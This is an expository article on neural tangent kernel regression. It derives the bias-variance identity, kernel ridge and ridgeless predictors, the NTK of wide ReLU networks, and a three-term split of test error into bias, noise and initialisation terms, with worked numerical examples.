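# Neural tangent kernel regression and the bias and variance terms of its test error

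## Squared test error, kernels and the basic bias-variance identity

Neural tangent kernel regression predicts a number from an input by comparing the input with examples whose answers are known. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is built from the gradients of a neural network's output with respect to its weights. Theorists of deep learning study the method because a very wide network, trained by gradient descent to reduce squared error, makes nearly the same predictions. Unlike most trained networks, kernel regression has a one-line formula for its predictions, which can be used to work out the size and sources of its errors on new inputs.

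The standard decomposition splits the expected error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they scatter around their own average. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied this decomposition to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* and reached a discouraging conclusion. A small network is biased because it can represent few functions. A network with very many hidden units can fit every training label, but its predictions may then depend heavily on which examples it was trained on. Very wide networks are the extreme case of this second problem, which is one reason to want exact formulas for them.

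### Regression and its test error

A regression problem starts from n training examples. Each has an input xᵢ, a list of d numbers, and a label yᵢ, a single number. The labels come from an unknown target function f* plus noise:

yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where the εᵢ are independent of one another and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance σ². A learning method turns the examples into a predictor f̂. Its squared test error at a new input x is (f̂(x) − f*(x))², and averaging this over new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs gives the test error of the predictor as a whole.

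We measure error against the noise-free target f*(x) throughout. Some authors instead compare the prediction with a fresh noisy label, which adds σ² to the expected error of every predictor, as Curth (2024) explains in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) use the noisy label in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, so one has to subtract the label noise variance σ² from their formulas before comparing them with ours.

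Test error must be measured at new inputs to distinguish between predictors that fit all their training labels exactly. At a training input xᵢ, any such predictor returns f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ, so its average squared error relative to f* is σ² there. Two such predictors can differ only at other inputs.

### The bias-variance identity

Fix one test input x and write t for the target value f*(x), which is just a number. The prediction f̂(x) is random, since a different training set would have produced a different one. Call it Z and its average μ. Then

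Z − t = (Z − μ) + (μ − t).

Squaring gives (Z − μ)² + (μ − t)² + 2(Z − μ)(μ − t). Now average over Z. The factor (μ − t) is a constant, and Z − μ averages to zero by the definition of μ, so the last term vanishes. What remains is the identity:

E(Z − t)² = (μ − t)² + E(Z − μ)².

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias (most papers call it the bias), and the second is the variance.

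Suppose the target value is 10 and three equally likely training sets lead to the predictions 6, 9 and 12. The errors are −4, −1 and 2, with squares 16, 1 and 4, so the expected squared error is 21/3 = 7. The mean prediction is 9, which gives a squared bias of 1. The deviations from the mean are −3, 0 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The squared bias and the variance add up to the expected squared error of 7. Averaging the three predictions would give 9, with a squared error of 1, because averaging over all the training sets removes the variance but does not change the bias.

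This decomposition fails for absolute error. The same three predictions have an expected absolute error of (4 + 1 + 2)/3 = 7/3. The natural centre is now the median, 9, which is off by 1, and the predictions' average distance from it is 2, so the two terms sum to 3 rather than 7/3. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that, up to an invertible change of variables, squared distance is the only symmetric loss function whose expected value splits cleanly into a bias and a variance.

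The identity is algebra and holds for every predictor. The bias-variance *tradeoff* is a separate claim, that a more flexible model has lower bias and higher variance, and it can fail. Curth shows this with a method that predicts the average label of the nearest few training inputs, and is more flexible when it uses fewer neighbours. In a simulation with 100 training examples and five input features, going from one neighbour up towards ten lowered the variance at new inputs, as expected, but also lowered the bias. The bias fell because the single nearest example may be some way from the test point, and several neighbours on different sides can represent that point better than one. A formula for the variance of a kernel method therefore doesn't determine its bias, which has to be worked out separately.

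### From linear ridge regression to kernels

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum wᵀx of the input's coordinates. Ridge regression chooses the weights w to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)² + δ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant δ ≥ 0 is the *ridge*, the price of large weights. Stack the inputs as the rows of an n by d matrix X and the labels in a vector y. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for δ > 0,

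w = (XᵀX + δI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with I the identity matrix. This requires inverting a d by d matrix. But XᵀX times Xᵀ is the same as Xᵀ times XXᵀ, so (XᵀX + δI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + δI), and moving the two inverses across turns the solution into

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹y.

The prediction at a new input is therefore wᵀx = (Xx)ᵀ(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹y. The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products xᵢᵀxⱼ between training inputs, and the entries of Xx are the inner products between the training inputs and x. The prediction therefore depends on the inputs only through these inner products.

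The same linear method can fit curved functions if we replace each input x with a longer list of features ψ(x). The formula depends only on the inner products k(x, x′) = ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′), which are often easy to compute even when the list is long or infinite. For a single number x, the features (1, √2·x, x²) have the inner product (1 + xx′)², so a method that uses this expression fits parabolas without computing the features.

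A *kernel* is a function k of two inputs that can play this role. The exact condition, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, state it, is that k is symmetric and that Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, for any finite list of inputs and any numbers cᵢ. The *kernel matrix* K is the n by n table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the training inputs. With k(x) for the column of values k(xᵢ, x), the predictor becomes

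f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y.

This is *kernel ridge regression*. The condition on k guarantees that K + δI is invertible for every positive δ. (Papers that average the training errors instead of summing them have nλ in place of δ.) For given inputs, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. This linearity makes the bias and variance computable.

A single training example shows the effect of the ridge δ. Let k(x₁, x₁) = 1. The prediction at x₁ is then y₁/(1 + δ), which shrinks the label towards zero. Over the label noise, its squared bias is δ²f*(x₁)²/(1 + δ)² and its variance is σ²/(1 + δ)². Suppose f*(x₁) = 2 and σ² = 1. With δ = 0, the expected error is 1, all of it variance. With δ = 1/4, the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.64, for a total of 0.8, which is the lowest any ridge can achieve. In general, the best ridge is σ²/f*(x₁)²,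 which is positive whenever there is noise. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also concludes, for ordinary ridge regression with many examples, that accepting a little bias in exchange for less variance lowers the expected error, though under assumptions it describes as optimistic.

### Ridgeless regression and the smallest-norm solution

Letting δ shrink to zero gives *ridgeless* regression. If K has an inverse, the predictor is

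f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

The predictor passes through every training label, including its noise. At a training input xⱼ, the vector k(xⱼ) is the j-th column of K, so k(xⱼ)ᵀK⁻¹y = yⱼ.

When there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the ridgeless formula gives the shortest. For example, if the only training example has features (1, 1) and label 2, the weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it. Their squared lengths are 4, 34 and 2, and the ridgeless solution is (1, 1). In general, let X be the matrix of features, so that XXᵀ = K and the ridgeless weights are w = XᵀK⁻¹y. Any other exact fit is w + u for some nonzero u with Xu = 0. Then wᵀu = yᵀK⁻¹Xu = 0, so the squared length of w + u is ‖w‖² + ‖u‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

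The same statement holds for functions. Every kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm on it (the reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and the norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it. Kernel ridge regression penalises the square of this norm. Kanagawa and colleagues obtain the ridgeless case by dividing the penalised objective by the penalty constant and letting that constant go to zero. In the limit, fitting the data becomes a hard constraint and only the norm is left to minimise. The solution is the *smallest-norm interpolating solution*, which *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) calls the kernel interpolation estimator. Whether it predicts well depends on which functions have a small norm, and working that out requires the kernel's eigenvalues.

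### Kernel eigenvalues and eigenfunctions

A kernel can act on a function by smearing it out: at each x, take the average of k(x, x′)φ(x′) over inputs x′ from the input distribution. For most functions φ the outcome has a different shape. The *eigenfunctions* are those that keep their shape and only change in size,

average over x′ of k(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) = λᵢφᵢ(x),

and the factor λᵢ is the *eigenvalue*. One can choose the eigenfunctions to be orthonormal, which means that φᵢ² averages to 1 and φᵢφⱼ averages to 0 for different i and j.

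Points on a circle make this concrete. Let the input be an angle θ, uniform over the circle, and let the kernel depend only on the angle between two points, k(θ, θ′) = g(θ − θ′), with g the same in both directions. Apply it to cos(mθ′), a wave with m full cycles around the circle. Writing θ′ = θ + u and expanding,

cos(m(θ + u)) = cos(mθ)cos(mu) − sin(mθ)sin(mu).

Averaging over u with weight g(u) cancels the sine part, because g(u) = g(−u), and leaves cos(mθ) multiplied by the average of g(u)cos(mu). The cosine is therefore an eigenfunction, and that average is its eigenvalue. The sine with m cycles is the cosine rotated, so it is also an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions on the circle are thus the constant function and the pairs √2·cos(mθ), √2·sin(mθ). Simon and colleagues use a version with ten evenly spaced points, where the kernel has ten eigenfunctions, most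 of them in such pairs.

How fast the eigenvalues fall depends on the kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues describe a family of kernels on the circle in which a whole number s sets the smoothness. The constant function has eigenvalue 1, and each wave with m cycles has eigenvalue 1/m²ˢ. For m = 1, 2, 3, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 when s = 1 and 1, 1/16, 1/81 when s = 2.

Mercer's theorem puts the kernel back together from these pieces. For a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs,

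k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′).

The functions √λᵢ·φᵢ(x) are therefore a valid list of features, and a function f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ has squared norm Σᵢ vᵢ²/λᵢ. In the circle family with s = 1, a wave with ten cycles has 100 times the squared norm of a wave of the same height with one cycle. With s = 2, the ratio is 10,000. The smallest-norm solution therefore fits the labels with slow waves as far as possible. This is a bias in the statistical sense, which helps when the target is smooth and hurts when it is not.

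The test error also splits into one term per eigenfunction. If the eigenfunctions can express both the predictor and the target, with coefficients v̂ᵢ and vᵢ respectively, the test error is Σᵢ(v̂ᵢ − vᵢ)². The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on the input distribution as well as on the kernel. For example, concentrating the inputs in one part of the circle changes them even if k stays the same.

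### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean and covariance functions determine it completely, and the covariance function is always a kernel. With mean zero, a draw has the form Σᵢ Zᵢ√λᵢ·φᵢ(x), where the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, so the patterns φᵢ with large eigenvalues λᵢ dominate it. An infinitely wide network with random weights computes such a function before training. Gaussian processes also give a second interpretation of kernel ridge regression. Kanagawa and colleagues show that if f* is drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k, and the label noise is Gaussian, then the average of f*(x) given the training labels is exactly the kernel ridge prediction with δ = σ².

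### What varies

The bias-variance identity holds for any source of randomness in the prediction. In kernel ridge regression, the training inputs enter through k(x) and K, and the label noise enters through y. In a trained network, the random starting weights are a further source. Geman and colleagues average over whole training sets, while *Just Interpolate* (2018), a paper on ridgeless kernel regression, holds the inputs fixed and averages over the noise alone. If the labels have no noise, the variance under the second definition is zero and the entire error counts as bias, even though new training inputs would still change the prediction. A statement about the variance of a predictor is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the training inputs, label noise and starting weights vary and which stay fixed.

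## From a wide network to a kernel predictor

A neural network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the ridge formula applies to a first-order approximation of the network rather than to the network itself. This approximation improves as the network gets wider. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the resulting kernel and proved that it stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width.

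### The linearised network

Let f(x; θ) be the output at input x of a network whose weights, from all layers together, form the list θ. Training starts from random weights θ₀, and f₀(x) = f(x; θ₀) is the function the network computes before training. Its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights is

f_lin(x; θ) = f₀(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at θ₀. This *linearised network* is linear in the weights but still curved in x, because the derivatives depend on x in a nonlinear way. It is linear regression with the features ∇f(x), and the numbers to be fitted are the changes in the weights. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel:

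k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is large for two inputs when the same changes in the weights move the outputs at both. The kernel of a finite network is called the *empirical* NTK, and it depends on the random initial weights θ₀. Jacot and colleagues proved that it converges to a fixed kernel as the hidden layers widen. This limit depends only on the depth, the variance of the initial weights and the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input.

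### Gradient flow on squared loss

Gradient descent on the loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² moves the weights repeatedly a small step downhill. As the steps shrink, the path approaches a smooth curve, the *gradient flow*:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)ᵀ(dθ/dt), which gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ kₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact for every network, provided that kₜ uses the gradients at the current weights. In a very wide network kₜ barely changes, so we can replace it with the starting kernel k. Let f₀(X) be the vector of starting outputs at the training inputs, and rₜ the vector of training errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ at time t. The equation at the training inputs becomes

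dr/dt = −Kr, with the solution rₜ = e^(−Kt)r₀.

The matrix e^(−Kt) has the same eigenvectors as K, with e^(−λt) in place of each eigenvalue λ. Substituting rₜ into the equation for a new input and integrating over time gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀(X)).

If K has an inverse, the exponential dies out and training ends at

f̂(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The trained network equals its starting function f₀ plus a ridgeless kernel regression fitted to the labels minus the starting outputs. This is the sum of the ridgeless predictor k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X). The second part is what remains of the random starting function after training. It is zero at the training inputs but not elsewhere, and it causes the initialisation term in the test error. Subtracting f₀ from the output throughout training removes it. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020)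 also describes removing it by starting two identical copies of the network and training their difference, divided by √2.

The solution at time t also shows that the network fits the labels faster along eigenvectors of K with larger eigenvalues. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, training has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the initial error by time t. At t = 5, this fraction is 99% for λ = 1 and 5% for λ = 0.01. Jacot and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early, since the directions with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier.

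### The ridge version

To get the ridge predictor, penalise the distance the weights have moved and minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_lin(xᵢ; θ))² + δ‖θ − θ₀‖².

With ω = θ − θ₀, this is ordinary ridge regression of the shifted labels yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) on the features ∇f(xᵢ). The formula from the previous section then gives

f̂(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The penalty has to pull the weights towards their random starting values. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero, which is a different problem.

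Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proposed this penalty for training sets with wrong labels and analysed it through the NTK. They assumed that the penalised network stays close to its linearisation, which Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) later proved in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*. Earlier arguments relied on the training error falling exponentially to zero, which cannot happen when the penalty prevents an exact fit. The 2025 paper showed that the gradient of the penalised loss falls exponentially, so the weights move only a bounded distance. With high probability, the outputs of the network and its linearisation then differ by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m throughout training, where m is the width and c depends on the architecture. For δ > 0, the proof does not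 require K to be invertible.

### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For some networks the limiting kernel has a closed form. Take one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ aⱼ relu(wⱼᵀx),

where relu(z) = max(0, z), and all the aⱼ and all the entries of the wⱼ start as independent standard Gaussians. Let the inputs have length 1, and let u = xᵀx′ be the cosine of the angle φ between two of them.

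The derivative of f with respect to aⱼ is √(2/m) relu(wⱼᵀx). With respect to wⱼ it is √(2/m) aⱼx if wⱼᵀx is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives at x and x′ and adding over all the weights gives two sums over the hidden units. As m grows, each becomes an average over a random Gaussian vector w, and the aⱼ² average to 1:

Θ(u) = 2u·P(wᵀx > 0 and wᵀx′ > 0) + 2E[relu(wᵀx)relu(wᵀx′)].

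The first term comes from the hidden weights wⱼ and the second from the output weights aⱼ.

Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ matters, and its direction is uniform around the circle. The directions with wᵀx > 0 fill a half circle, as do those with wᵀx′ > 0, and the two half circles overlap in an arc of π − φ out of 2π. The probability is therefore (π − φ)/2π, and the first term is uκ₀(u) with

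κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π.

For the second term, write the part of w in the plane as a length ρ at an angle ψ from x. The average of ρ² is 2, so the term equals 2·2/(2π) times the integral of cos ψ·cos(ψ − φ) over the same arc. The integral is ½((π − φ)cos φ + sin φ), and the term becomes

κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

Together,

Θ(u) = uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u),

which is the formula that Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, analyse. For inputs of other lengths, one multiplies Θ(u) by ‖x‖‖x′‖.

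| Cosine u | Hidden weights, uκ₀(u) | Output weights, κ₁(u) | Kernel Θ(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| −0.5 | −0.167 | 0.109 | −0.058 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function κ₁ is also Q, the covariance of this network's outputs at initialization, because the average of f₀(x)f₀(x′) over the random weights is the same Gaussian average. If we train only the output weights, the kernel is Q.

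For example, if two training inputs are at right angles, the kernel matrix has 2 on its diagonal and 1/π ≈ 0.318 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2.318, for the direction (1, 1), and 1.682, for (1, −1). If both labels are 1 and f₀ is zero, the prediction halfway between the inputs, where u = 0.707 and the kernel is 1.286, is 2 × 1.286/2.318 = 1.11. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, the prediction there is 0, and training takes longer because the eigenvalue for (1, −1) is smaller.

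Bietti and Mairal show that, for inputs uniform on the unit sphere, the kernel's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the counterparts on the sphere of waves on the circle. They also show that the nonzero eigenvalues fall with the degree k of the harmonic as 1/kᵈ. For κ₁ alone they fall faster, as 1/kᵈ⁺². On the circle, where d = 2, these are the rates 1/k² and 1/k⁴ of the s = 1 and s = 2 kernels in the previous section. Training the hidden weights therefore makes rapidly varying functions easier to fit. All odd degrees above 1 have eigenvalue zero, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z makes f(x) − f(−x) linear in x. Adding bias terms (trainable constants inside the hidden units) can remove this restriction.

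### Deeper networks

For a network with more hidden layers, the kernel follows from a recursion. Jacot and colleagues derived it for general activation functions, and for ReLU it needs only κ₀ and κ₁. With unit inputs, no bias terms and the same scaling at each layer, start from q₀ = Θ₀ = u and compute, for each hidden layer ℓ,

q_ℓ = κ₁(q_ℓ₋₁),

Θ_ℓ = q_ℓ + Θ_ℓ₋₁κ₀(q_ℓ₋₁).

Here q_ℓ is the initial-output covariance of a network with ℓ hidden layers, and Θ_ℓ is the network's NTK. In the second line, q_ℓ comes from the output weights and the product comes from all the layers below. One step of the recursion gives the two-layer formula.

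For orthogonal inputs, a second step gives q₂ = 0.494 and Θ₂ = 0.686. The kernel of an input with itself rises from 2 to 3. Dividing the kernel for orthogonal inputs by this value gives 0.16 with one hidden layer and 0.23 with two, so by this measure orthogonal inputs are more similar under the deeper network's kernel.

### Why the weights barely move

The derivation assumed that the gradients stay near their starting values while the outputs travel all the way to the labels. Both can happen because the number of weights is so large. Under gradient flow, the linearised network changes its weights only by combinations of the n gradients ∇f(xᵢ). It therefore ends at the smallest change that fits the labels, with squared length

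‖θ − θ₀‖² = (y − f₀(X))ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The right side approaches a limit that does not depend on the width, so wider networks spread a similar total change over more weights. In the example with two orthogonal inputs and both labels equal to 1, the squared length of the weight change is 2/2.318 = 0.863. A network of width m in this example has 3m weights, with starting values of typical size 1. The root-mean-square change per weight is therefore 0.054 at width 100 and 0.0054 at width 10,000.

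The output still moves by a full unit because the small weight changes all push it in the same direction. Each weight has a derivative of order 1/√m and changes by an amount of order 1/√m, so it contributes about 1/m, and the contributions from order m weights add up to order 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output only by about 1/√m.

How much the gradients change depends on the second derivatives. In a one-hidden-layer network with a smooth activation function, changing wⱼ alters only the derivatives belonging to unit j. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to the hidden weights therefore has no entries linking different units, and its largest eigenvalue is of order √(log m/m). Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, gives an explicit bound for the case in which only the hidden weights train and the network has the prefactor 1/√m. If the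 second derivative of the activation function is at most B, the network and its linearisation differ at x by at most

(B/(2√m))·maxⱼ|aⱼ|·‖x‖²‖θ − θ₀‖².

The ReLU has a kink at zero, where this argument breaks down. The guarantee that Sutherland quotes for it shrinks only as m^(−1/6).

### Output scale and parametrisation

Width is not the underlying cause of this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it *lazy training* and show that almost any smooth model can be made to train this way. For squared loss, a model trains lazily if

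(initial error) × (size of the second derivatives)/(size of the first derivatives)² is much less than 1.

Multiplying the model's output by a constant α multiplies its first and second derivatives by α, so the ratio of the second derivative to the square of the first falls as 1/α. This helps only if the initial error stays bounded, so the model starts with zero output. A model with a large output scale can reach the labels with a tiny change in its weights, and its gradients stay nearly constant over that change.

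The effect of width depends on the network's prefactor. For a two-layer network of width m with prefactor α(m), Chizat and colleagues bound the expected ratio by a constant times the sum 1/√m + 1/(mα(m)). With the prefactor √(2/m) used above, both terms go to zero as m grows. With a prefactor of 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and the network can instead approach the *mean-field* limit, in which the hidden units' weights still change during training.

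Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy networks perform well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when its output was scaled up by 10⁷ to make its training lazy. The scaled network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, although it had more than enough weights to fit them all. They attribute this to a badly conditioned linearised model, one whose kernel matrix has a very wide range of eigenvalues. The accuracy gap therefore comes partly from slow training and does not measure how well the fully trained kernel predictor would do. They cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%.

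The kernel also depends on where the network's scaling factors are placed. The formulas above use the *NTK parametrisation*, in which the weights start with variance of order 1 and are multiplied by explicit factors such as √(2/m). In the *standard* parametrisation, the starting weights are small instead, with variance of order 1/m in the output layer. Both compute the same functions at the start but have different gradients. In the two-layer network with standard weights, the output layer contributes order m to the kernel and the hidden layer contributes order 1. A single learning rate small enough for the output layer then leaves the hidden layer almost untrained, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that in the limit the first layer and the bias terms do not train at all. Rescaling each layer's learning rate by the appropriate power of the width makes the two parametrisations equivalent.

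### Checks on finite networks

Jacot and colleagues compared ReLU networks with four layers of weights at widths 500 and 10,000. They plotted the empirical NTK between a fixed point on the unit circle and every other point, for ten random initializations at each width, before training and after 200 steps. The average over initializations was nearly the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied less at width 10,000. During training, the kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but barely changed at width 10,000. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, which ReLU is not, but these plots suggest the result extends to ReLU.

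In a second test, networks were trained on four points of the circle for 1,000 steps. Over ten random starts, the trained functions had a mean and spread close to those given by the infinite-width formula, even at width 50. Predictions can therefore agree with the limit at widths where the kernel still fluctuates.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, with high probability, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training. The result requires the smallest eigenvalue of K to be positive and the learning rate to be below a threshold set by the eigenvalues of K.

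They then measured how the changes depend on the width m, using networks with three hidden ReLU layers trained for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The relative change of the input and output weights fell as 1/√m, and that of the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/m. These rates are expected if the total movement of the weights does not depend on width, because a matrix between two hidden layers has m² entries of order 1 and hence a norm of order m, while the norms of the input and output weights grow only as √m. The change in the empirical NTK fell at a rate closer to 1/m than to the proven bound of 1/√m.

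The difference between a finite network's empirical NTK at initialization and the infinite-width kernel shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m. The empirical NTK at initialization therefore predicted the training of a given network better than the infinite-width kernel did. Its random fluctuations also add variance in finite networks.

The agreement extended to larger models. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with squared loss, and its outputs and accuracy closely matched those of its linearisation. These results are compatible with those of Chizat and colleagues, who compared lazy networks with ordinarily trained ones on CIFAR-10, because Lee and colleagues used very wide layers and learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow. They also found that the error of the linearisation grows with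 the size of the training set.

### Classification losses

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. With two classes, the output f is converted to a probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. To match a label of 0 or 1, the probability must be exactly 0 or 1, which no finite output produces. Training therefore keeps pushing the outputs further from zero, so the weights cannot stay near their starting values forever.

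*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the kernel does not stay close to its limit either. For fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width, the empirical NTK at some point in training differs from its limit by at least λ₀/(2n²) for some pair of inputs, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, all the training errors would shrink to zero and the outputs would diverge, which in these networks would make the kernel diverge too.

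The bound does not shrink with width, which rules out the uniform convergence that holds for squared loss. It is small, though, at λ₀ divided by two million for 1,000 training points. The evidence for large changes comes from experiments in which a network of width 500 was trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and its kernel kept growing over 100,000 passes through the data. A sufficiently wide network still stays close to its linearisation over a fixed training time, so the failure concerns training that continues indefinitely.

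Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found that training stays lazy under either of two conditions. The first is a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, which works even with labels of exactly 0 and 1. The second is a positive target probability for every class, as in *label smoothing*, where 0.95 and 0.05 might replace 1 and 0. In either case, the class probabilities of the network and of its linearisation differ by at most order (log m)^c/√m throughout training. The result concerns the kernel of the raw output f, before the conversion to probabilities. The kernel of the probabilities does change.

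In a repeat of Yu and colleagues' odd-even experiment, the kernel diverged with 0-1 labels and no penalty but stayed almost constant with a penalty of 0.01. With label smoothing alone, it settled, but only after moving visibly from its starting value, because the width needed for lazy training can be much larger in that case.

The resulting predictors relate to kernel regression in different ways. With smoothed labels and no penalty, a two-class network ends where its probabilities equal their targets, so f at a training input is the logarithm of the target odds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 or its negative. Elsewhere it follows the ridgeless formula above with these values as the labels. With the penalty δ, the outputs at the training inputs solve

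f̂(X) = f₀(X) − (1/δ)K(p − y),

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Replacing p with f̂(X) would give back the ridge predictor. But p is a nonlinear function of f̂(X), so the equation has no closed-form solution and the predictions are no longer linear in the labels, the property that makes bias and variance computable for squared loss.

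## The split for a fixed set of training inputs

The predictions of a very wide network trained on squared loss are linear in two random quantities, the label noise and the function f₀ that the network computes before training. If the training inputs are fixed, the expected squared error at a test input x is therefore an exact sum of three terms.

### Deriving the three terms

Let w = (K + δI)⁻¹k(x), a vector with one weight per training example. The ridge predictor from the previous section is then

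f̂(x) = f₀(x) + w·(y − f₀(X)).

Put y = f*(X) + ε and subtract the target value f*(x). The error is −A + B + C, where

A = f*(x) − w·f*(X),

B = w·ε,

C = f₀(x) − w·f₀(X).

A is the part of the target that the weighted sum of training values misses, B is the label noise that reaches the prediction, and C is what remains of the starting function. The squared error is

A² + B² + C² − 2AB − 2AC + 2BC.

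We now average over the label noise and the random starting weights. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is the same for every random start, so w and A are constants. The noise averages to zero, so AB does too. The starting function averages to zero at every input because the output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so AC also averages to zero. The noise is independent of the starting weights, so the average of BC is the product of the averages of B and C, which are both zero.

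The squares remain. The noise values are independent with variance σ², so B² averages to σ²‖w‖². For C², let q(x, x′) be the covariance of f₀(x) and f₀(x′), with q(X, x) for its values between the training inputs and x, and Q for the matrix over pairs of training inputs. Expanding the square gives

E(f̂(x) − f*(x))² = (f*(x) − w·f*(X))² + σ²‖w‖² + [q(x, x) − 2w·q(X, x) + wᵀQw].

These are the *fixed-input bias*, the *noise term* and the *initialisation term*. The last two add up to the variance over label noise and starting weights.

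Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved the case without noise or ridge. In their version, the initialisation term is the expected squared error of the same kernel regression when the function to be learned is f₀.

The split is easy to check at a training input xⱼ. With no ridge, the prediction there is the label yⱼ, so w has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The bias is then f*(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ) = 0, the noise term is σ², and the initialisation term is q(xⱼ, xⱼ) − 2q(xⱼ, xⱼ) + q(xⱼ, xⱼ) = 0.

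### Two training inputs on a circle

The previous section's example uses the two-layer ReLU kernel Θ and two training inputs at right angles. Here the training inputs are at 0° and 90° on the unit circle, the test input is at 45°, there is no ridge, and σ² = 0.1. Both weights are then 1.286/2.318 = 0.555.

If the target is constantly 1, the weighted sum of training values is 1.109, and the bias is (1 − 1.109)² = 0.012. The noise term is 0.1 × 2 × 0.555² = 0.062. For the initialisation term, the covariance function is κ₁, so q(x, x) = 1, both entries of q(X, x) are 0.755, and Q has 1 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it. The term is

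1 − 2(2 × 0.555 × 0.755) + 2 × 0.555² × 1.318 = 1 − 1.676 + 0.811 = 0.135.

The expected squared error is 0.209, and almost two thirds of it comes from the random starting function.

If the target is instead the product of the two coordinates, x₁x₂, it is zero at both training inputs and 0.5 at the test input, so the bias is 0.25. The other two terms stay the same because neither involves the target, and the total becomes 0.447.

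| Test input | Weights | Bias, target 1 | Bias, target x₁x₂ | Noise term | Initialisation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (a training input) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 45° | (0.555, 0.555) | 0.012 | 0.250 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| 225° | (−0.055, −0.055) | 1.234 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 1.019 |

At 225°, on the far side of the circle, the training labels have almost no influence, so the noise term is close to zero. But the prediction is still mostly the starting function, and its variance is slightly above the 1 it had before training.

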